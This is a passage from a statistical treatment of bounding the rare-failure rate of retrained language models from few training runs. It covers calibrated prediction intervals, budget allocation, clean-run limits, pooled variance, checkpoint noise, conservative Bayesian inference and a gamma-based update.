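- The range from the lowest to the highest past count contained nearly every new count when there were many groups, and Menssen and Rathjens advise against it because its error rate isn't fixed.

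That last criticism matters less for a safety limit. The chance that the next count exceeds the highest of J past counts is known to be at most 1/(J + 1), and a developer loses little if a limit from 100 runs is more cautious than a 95% limit. The rule is misleading only when someone calls the range from five groups a 95% interval, because the next count falls outside that range about a third of the time.

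Menssen and Rathjens recommend a calibrated interval instead. For an upper limit on the failures of the next run, the procedure would go as follows:

1. Estimate the mean failure rate and the overdispersion from the J tested runs.
2. Use these estimates to simulate thousands of sets of J runs, each with one further run.
3. In each set, estimate the mean and overdispersion again and calculate a limit as the mean plus a trial multiplier times the standard error of prediction.
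4. Adjust the multiplier until the limit holds for the further run in 95% of the sets.
5. Use that multiplier with the real data.

The simulated counts are skewed like the real ones, so the multiplier for the upper limit is larger than the 1.645 used for a normal distribution. For the eight runs, the uncalibrated formula with 1.645 gives a limit of 49 failures, which is again below the worst count.

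With 18,000 cells per group, calibrated intervals had coverage close to the stated level in most settings, even with five past groups. The exceptions included settings with fewer than ten groups and 500 times the binomial variance. *Prediction intervals for overdispersed Poisson data and their application* (2024) reports the same pattern for counts with means of 5, 20 and 100. Uncalibrated intervals covered too little when there were fewer than 20 overdispersed groups. Calibration brought coverage close to the stated level with five groups.

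These are the most encouraging results for a developer with few runs, but the simulations drew their groups from a smooth population like the one the intervals assume. No calibration can account for a separate group of bad runs if the tested runs include none of them.

In the same simulations, Bayesian limits from a mixed model with normally distributed log-odds had roughly the right coverage. Limits from a beta-binomial model with one fixed prior for all settings had too low coverage unless there were 100 groups, and Menssen and Rathjens suggest that the prior needs adjusting to each data set.

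Coverage gets worse when events are so rare that many groups have none. In a second set of simulations, Menssen and Rathjens used groups of 50 animals, with event rates down to 1%. Estimates of overdispersion were biased downwards, and about ten groups were needed for acceptable coverage. *Meta-analysis with zero-event studies*, a comparison of methods for estimating average effects, found that binomial mixed models need enough studies, and it cites earlier work suggesting that they need more than about ten events in total. Three runs with four failures in total meet neither condition.

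### Dividing a budget between runs and outputs

A developer with a fixed budget can train more runs or test each run on more outputs. The best split depends on the purpose. A simple formula gives the best split for estimating μ, the recipe's mean failure rate.

Let C be the cost of training a run and c the cost of generating and labelling one output. With J runs and n outputs each, the variance of the estimated mean is approximately

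(μ/n + τ²)/J

A budget B pays for J = B/(C + cn) runs, so the variance becomes

(μ/n + τ²)(C + cn)/B

Multiplying out the brackets gives two terms that depend on n: μC/n, which falls as n grows, and τ²cn, which rises. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, and this gives

n = √(C / (c · μ · (τ/μ)²))

The product μ · (τ/μ)² approximately equals the intra-run correlation ρ. The best number of outputs per run does not depend on the budget, so a larger budget should be used for more runs.

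Suppose post-training a model costs $300 and each output costs a tenth of a cent to generate and judge, so a run costs as much as 300,000 outputs. With the eight-run example's ρ of 0.00024, the formula gives an optimum of about 35,000 outputs per run. If the developer also repeats pretraining, each run costs more and the optimum rises. In the study by Chang and colleagues, pretraining and post-training together took about 26 times the compute of post-training alone. At that ratio, with the same ρ, the optimum would rise about fivefold, to around 180,000 outputs per run.

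The formula needs a value for τ/μ before the experiment, but a rough guess is enough. In this example, using half or twice the best number of outputs raises the standard error of the mean by only about 2%.

This optimum isn't suitable for setting a limit on the next run's failure rate. The eight-run experiment, with 100,000 outputs per run, would cost $3,200 at these prices. The table shows other ways to spend the same amount. The last column uses the expected value of s, which is the square root of the sum of 0.81 and the sampling variance.

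| Runs | Outputs per run | Standard error of the mean, per 100,000 outputs | 95% limit for the next run, relative to the typical rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20,000 | 6.6 | 11 times |
| 9 | 56,000 | 6.6 | 7.7 times |
| 8 | 100,000 | 6.9 | 7.2 times |
| 7 | 157,000 | 7.3 | 7.2 times |
| 5 | 340,000 | 8.6 | 8.7 times |
| 4 | 500,000 | 9.6 | 11 times |

The mean is most precise with nine or ten runs and short tests, while the limit for the next run is lowest with seven or eight runs and tests three to five times as long as the 35,000-output optimum. Sampling noise in the runs' counts partly cancels when the developer averages over them, but it also makes the runs look more different than they are, which raises s and therefore the limit.

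Short tests can also produce runs with no failures. A run with a true failure rate of 3 in 100,000 outputs has a 55% chance of showing no failures in 20,000, and the log-scale formula would then not work. The 11 in the first row is therefore optimistic.

Quadrupling the number of runs halves the standard error of the mean, whatever the starting number, but the upper limit on the next run's failure rate soon levels off. A developer who already has ten runs and wants to reduce that limit will gain more from changing the recipe so that its runs differ less than from training another ten.

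If a limit assumes no particular shape for the distribution of failure rates across runs, the required probability determines the number of runs, and the budget affects only how thoroughly each run can be tested. At the same prices, with 100,000 outputs per run, 19 post-training runs cost $7,600 and 59 cost $23,600. If the claim covers new pretraining runs, the compute figures from Chang and colleagues imply that 19 of them would cost as much as about 490 post-training runs, even for a one-billion-parameter model.

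## What can be claimed from few runs or from runs without failures

Most developers have far fewer than 19 runs of a recipe, and those runs may show no failures. Without failures, the log-scale limits don't work, and the maximum-likelihood estimate of the between-run variance is zero.

### Clean runs and the share of bad runs

Suppose that a share w of a recipe's runs is bad and that testing always exposes a bad run. The chance that J runs all come out clean is then (1 − w)^J. Setting this to 5% gives the 95% upper limit on w:

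1 − 0.05^(1/J)

| Clean runs (J) | 95% upper limit on the share of bad runs |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |

If five training runs each produce 100,000 outputs without a failure, pooling them gives 500,000 outputs, and the rule of three puts an upper limit of 0.0006% on the failure rate. This limit is correct for the average failure rate of those five models, but it doesn't bound the failure rate of a sixth.

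Without further assumptions, the 95% limit on μ, the recipe's mean failure rate, is also 45%. A run with failure rate p stays clean over n outputs with probability (1 − p)^n, which is at most 1 − p. Averaged over runs, the chance that one run is clean is at most 1 − μ, so the chance that J runs are all clean is at most (1 − μ)^J. The limit is this high because it allows for a recipe in which 45% of runs fail on every output. A developer who is sure that no run can fail on more than 1% of outputs can lower the limit to 0.45%, which is still 750 times the pooled limit. The five tests can't show that this 1% cap holds.

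### Bad runs that the test misses

A test of n outputs exposes a run with failure rate c with probability 1 − (1 − c)^n, and it exposes worse runs more often. To limit the share of runs with failure rates above c, the tester divides the limit in the table by this probability. For tests of 100,000 outputs, the results are:

| Failure rate that counts as bad | Chance of exposing a run at that rate | Limit after 5 clean runs | Limit after 20 clean runs |
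|---|---|---|---|
| Above 1 in 10,000 | over 99.9% | 45% | 14% |
| Above 1 in 50,000 | 86% | 52% | 16% |
| Above 1 in 100,000 | 63% | 71% | 22% |
| Above 1 in 1,000,000 | 10% | none | none |

A judge that misses failures weakens the claim further. If it catches only half of them, the chance of detecting a run that fails once in 100,000 outputs drops from 63% to 39%. Five clean runs then set no upper limit on the share of such runs, and twenty set a limit of 35%.

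Sorting runs into clean and not clean also discards information. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026) shows how much this can matter for small networks trained on grid-world tasks. For networks with a built-in memory, evaluation noise accounted for 16% of the variance between seeds in final test success, but 76% of the variance in a yes-or-no verdict on whether a run had "acquired" the task. When the researchers replayed the same saved models with three new sampling seeds, the verdict changed for 8 of the 30 runs. The interval for the verdict's real between-seed variance ran from 0 to 0.082, so 30 runs were not enough to show whether the seeds differed at all on this measure.

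### One run

Suppose a developer has one run, with no failures in 100,000 outputs. If every run of the training recipe has a failure rate of one in a million, this result has a probability of about 90%. If 90% of runs never fail and the other 10% fail on 1% of outputs, the probability is also 90%. The developer therefore can't use this result to tell the two populations apart, even though the relative spread between runs, τ/μ, is zero in the first and 3 in the second, and their mean failure rates differ by a factor of 1,000.

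Ten million clean outputs would rule out the first population, but they would still be consistent with a population in which every run fails once in a billion outputs. Splitting the outputs into batches doesn't help either, because every batch comes from the same weights. A single run with failures also can't show how much failure rates vary between runs, because its count is evidence only about its own rate.

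Using the worst run so far as a limit still works with one run, but the claim is weak. The second run's failure rate has at most a 55% chance (50% plus 5%) of exceeding the first run's 95% upper limit of 0.003%.

Comparisons between recipes often rest on single runs too. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* initially compared one score per recipe, as if a second run would give the same number. Varying the seed showed that the variation from training was roughly twice the benchmark's sampling error, which is the error bar that papers usually quote.

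### Borrowing the spread from other recipes

A developer with one or two runs can estimate the spread from runs of other recipes. If recipe r has J_r runs with sample variance s_r², the pooled variance is

s² = Σ(J_r − 1)s_r² / Σ(J_r − 1)

The denominator is the number of degrees of freedom. Two runs of one recipe give only one degree of freedom, but two runs of each of fifteen recipes give fifteen.

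Sengupta (2026), in *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?*, did this for small language models with about 51 million active parameters. He trained 16 configurations with two seeds each, and one of them with three more. The pooled standard deviation of the final loss was 0.0036, with 19 degrees of freedom. Before repeating any runs, he had estimated the noise from the differences between configurations, using a method that assumes most changes to a recipe have no effect. Many of the changes did have an effect, so that estimate was about 0.020, nearly six times as large. The pooled estimate therefore needs to come from runs that repeat the same configuration with different seeds.

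The gain from borrowing can be large. Suppose the logarithms of failure rates have a pooled standard deviation of 0.8 with 19 degrees of freedom. One run of a new recipe then gives a 95% upper limit for the next run of 7 times its own measured rate, if it had enough failures to make sampling noise small. Without borrowing, three runs of the new recipe give a limit of 15 times their typical rate.

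This assumes that all the recipes have the same spread. For failure rates, that is more plausible on the log-odds scale than on the raw probability scale, where a recipe that fails once in a million outputs can't have the same τ as one that fails once in a hundred. If the new recipe's true spread were 1.6 instead of 0.8, the limit would be wrong about one time in five instead of one in twenty.

Repeated runs of the new recipe could show that the assumption of equal variances is false, but two runs per recipe are a very weak check. Even if two recipes have the same true variance, the larger of two variance estimates, each from two runs, will be more than 600 times the smaller about 5% of the time. Sengupta acknowledges that two seeds can't establish equal variances.

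There is better evidence on whether one spread fits different behaviours of the same models. In *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models*, Meister, Altıntaş and Bosselut (2026) trained models with 1.27 billion parameters and pooled the variation between seeds over five tokenizers, the programs that split text into the units a model reads. For each outcome with one value per run, the estimate had seven degrees of freedom. The standard deviation of a single language's loss was 0.0023 bits per byte for the 31 languages in the training data. Across a set of 214 languages, most of them nearly absent from training, it was 0.0146, about six times as much. Among the 31 trained languages, those with less training data also tended to vary more. A spread measured on well-trained behaviour may therefore be much too small for behaviour that the training data barely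 cover, which probably includes some rare failures.

Pooled runs can also contain less information than the same number of independent runs. In Sengupta's study, configurations with the same seed received the same batches of data, so their errors may be correlated. *Who Moved the Frontier?* (2026) allows for this by treating runs that share a seed as one block. Its 26 short training runs then leave only about two degrees of freedom for most comparisons.

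That study and the one by Meister and colleagues varied only the initial weights and kept the data order fixed. This may leave out little of the variation in average loss. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), models with 300 million parameters had a standard deviation in loss of 0.0082 when both the initial weights and the data order changed, 0.0076 when only the weights changed, and 0.0072 when only the order changed. Each figure comes from five models, so none is precise enough to rank the sources of variation. These studies didn't measure rare failures, so a developer can reuse the pooling method but not the numbers.

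### Borrowing from smaller models

Training a small model repeatedly takes little compute. *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (2026) describes five runs of a model with 50 million parameters. The researchers subtracted the noise due to the finite validation set from the total variance, which lowered the standard deviation of the loss only from 0.00270 to 0.00267, so nearly all the variation came from the seeds. They limit this conclusion to that scale and validation set.

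Using such an estimate for a large model assumes that the spread doesn't change with size, or changes in a known way. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, found that it does change when they measured how far the next-word predictions of models with different seeds diverge during training. After an early period of divergence, the predictions of larger models converged again faster, while those of smaller models never did. Predictions of frequent words also converged more reliably than predictions of infrequent ones.

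This suggests that a small model's spread is often too large for a big one, so a limit based on it would be cautious. But the small model's spread can be too small when a behaviour appears only above a threshold size. If none of the small models can produce a harmful output, their spread is zero, while some runs of a larger model near the threshold could be able to produce it and others not.

A developer can check the assumption by repeating training at several small sizes and seeing whether the same failure's rate varies equally between runs at each size. But with five runs at each of two sizes, one standard deviation has to be about three times the other for the difference to be significant at the 5% level. *PolyPythias* (2025), a collection of fifty pretraining runs at several sizes, allows a better comparison for common outputs. Even if the spread is constant across small sizes, the small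 runs can't show that it stays the same in the large model.

### Checkpoint noise in place of seed noise

Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, throughout training. The score changes from one checkpoint to the next, and measuring this variation requires no new runs. *Signal and Noise* proposes the standard deviation over the last few checkpoints, divided by their mean, as a cheap substitute for seed noise. To test the idea, the researchers trained ten one-billion-parameter models with different initial weights and ten with different data orders, which took 23,000 GPU-hours. Across benchmarks, checkpoint noise predicted the noise from initial weights with an R² of 0.82 and the noise from data order with an R² of 0.86. (R² is the share of variation that a fitted line accounts for.)

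These figures show that benchmarks with noisy checkpoints also tend to have noisy seeds, but the two kinds of noise may differ in size. R² would be the same if seed noise were always three times checkpoint noise. Some of the correlation could come from benchmark size, since having fewer questions makes both measures noisier.

Using variation between a run's checkpoints to estimate variation between runs assumes that the two are related for rare failures and that the developer knows the factor that converts one into the other. The estimate can be badly wrong if runs fall into distinct groups. All the late checkpoints of a good run may be good and all those of a bad run bad, so a developer can't tell from either run's checkpoints that the other kind of run exists. Two or three complete runs are enough to expose a large error of this type if their failure rates differ by much more than those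 of the checkpoints within each run. If the runs agree, they may all belong to the same group.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

A Bayesian analysis of few runs depends heavily on its prior, and developers rarely have grounds for choosing a full prior distribution. Engineers who assess safety-critical software have the same difficulty, and some use conservative Bayesian inference. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, give a general solution. The assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence justifies, such as a probability for each of a few ranges of the failure rate. The method then updates every prior consistent with these beliefs on the test results and reports the least favourable answer.

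The same mathematics applies to the share of bad runs. Suppose a developer is 90% sure, before testing, that at most 1% of a recipe's runs are bad, and has no view on how the remaining 10% of probability is spread over larger shares. The developer then tests five runs, finds none bad, and wants to know how likely the next run is to be bad.

The worst prior puts the whole 90% on a share of exactly 1%, the highest value that the belief allows. It puts the other 10% on a single higher share. If that share were close to 100%, the five clean runs would almost rule it out, and if it were close to 1%, it would add little risk. The most damaging value is about 18%. The chance that the next run is bad is then

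(0.9 · 0.99⁵ · 0.01 + 0.1 · 0.82⁵ · 0.18) / (0.9 · 0.99⁵ + 0.1 · 0.82⁵) ≈ 1.7%

Before the tests, the worst case was 10.9%, so the five clean runs lowered it considerably. But the result depends on the initial belief. If the developer had been only 50% sure, the worst case after the tests would be 5.9%. A uniform prior, which treats every share of bad runs as equally likely, gives one in seven, or about 14%. With no prior belief, the method supports no claim, because it must then allow a prior on which nearly every run is bad, and five clean runs can't rule that out.

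If one of the five runs were bad, nothing could be claimed. The worst prior would then put the 90% on a share of exactly zero, which the bad run rules out, and the other 10% on a share close to 100%. Salako and Muhammad find the same for software: once a failure has occurred, the assessor needs beliefs about at least three ranges to claim anything. They argue that this shows only that the stated beliefs were too weak to exclude a very bad system, so it isn't excessive caution.

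In their main numerical result, most of the apparent strength of an assessment comes from details of the prior that nobody had justified. An assessor with a uniform prior on the failure rate needs 4,602 tests without failure to be 99% sure that the software will handle its next 46 requests. A second assessor keeps only the probabilities which that prior gives to failure rates below one in a million, between one in a million and one in 10,000, and above one in 10,000, and needs 46,861 tests, about ten times as many. If one test fails, the two assessors need 9,229 and 52,320 tests in total.

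The method's results are conservative only if its model's assumptions hold. Salako and Muhammad assume that tests are independent, and they cite earlier work in which small departures from independence had a significant effect. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) extends conservative inference to tests that may be correlated. Independence is plausible for training runs if each has fresh randomness, but not for outputs pooled over several runs.

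The closest precedent for a retrained model is a software system that replaces an older one. *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) combines the old system's failure record with the assessor's confidence that the new one is better. *Proofs of Conservative Confidence Bounds on PFD, Using Claims of Improved Reliability* (Salako, Strigini and Zhao, 2021) derives the worst-case confidence in the new system after both systems have run without failure. The results apply when there is evidence that the new system is at least as reliable as the old.

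This kind of support is much weaker for a retrained sibling. By exchangeability, the sibling has about an even chance of being worse than one old run, unless ties are common. The prior can then assign nearly half its probability to the sibling being worse than the old model, and the old model's record doesn't limit how much worse. A developer who changed the training recipe to make the model safer might justify more confidence, but would need evidence that the change works.

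In *Conservative claims for the probability of perfection of a software-based system*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues use experience with similar earlier systems to support a different claim, that a new system is free of faults. That claim is harder to apply to language models. A model that samples from its full vocabulary gives every text some probability, so its failure rate usually can't be exactly zero.

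### Testing the retrained model itself

Once the new model exists, the developer can learn more about its failure rate from a short direct test than from all the earlier runs. For example, the eight invented runs failed 120 times in 800,000 outputs, with an estimated mean rate μ of 0.00015 and a between-run variance τ² of 3.66 × 10⁻⁸.

The calculation fits a gamma distribution to the population of failure rates. For rare failures, this is almost the same as the beta distribution, but it is simpler to update. A gamma distribution with parameters α and β has mean α/β and variance α/β². Matching these to the estimates gives

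β = μ/τ² ≈ 4,100 and α = μβ ≈ 0.61

The gamma density is proportional to p^(α − 1) · e^(−βp). If the new run fails x times in n outputs, the likelihood is approximately proportional to p^x · e^(−np). Their product is proportional to another gamma density, with parameters α + x and β + n. The earlier runs therefore count as much as 4,100 outputs of the new run with 0.61 failures among them.

Testing the old models on ten times as many outputs would hardly change this figure. If the relative spread were 0.1 instead of 1.3, the earlier runs would be worth about 670,000 outputs by the same formula.

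Suppose the new model produces no failures in 20,000 outputs. The parameters become 0.61 and 24,100:

| Evidence | Estimated failure rate of the new run | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| Eight earlier runs only | 0.015% | 0.054% |
| 20,000 clean outputs of the new run only | not estimated | 0.015% |
| Both | 0.0026% | 0.0091% |

At a tenth of a cent per output, the new test costs $20, compared with $3,200 for the eight-run experiment. Its limit of 0.015% is less than a third of the limit from the earlier runs, and it doesn't depend on exchangeability or on the shape of the population. The test would also almost certainly detect a run that fails on 1% of outputs, even if none of the eight earlier runs had failed that often. But it can't help someone who has to approve a recipe before anyone trains the next model.

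The combined limit of 0.0091% is less secure. Adding 4,100 clean outputs to the 20,000 would lower the rule-of-three limit only to 0.012%. The rest of the reduction comes from the shape of the gamma distribution, which gives 15% of runs a failure rate below one in 100,000 outputs, although none of the eight runs had a measured rate that low. The maximum-likelihood fit counts the earlier runs as more clean outputs, about 7,800, yet gives a higher combined limit of 0.012%.

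The calculation also treats μ and τ as known. Without the worst run, the remaining seven would be worth about 26,000 outputs instead of 4,100, so one run changes the answer by a factor of six. The gamma distribution does not allow for a separate group of bad runs, and the update assumes that the recipe is unchanged and that every output answers a fresh prompt. Both the old and the new tests also need the two conditions that *A Formalism for Conservative Claims about Dependability* lists for failure-free software testing. The judge must report a failure exactly when there is one, and each test input must be as likely to appear in the test as in real use.
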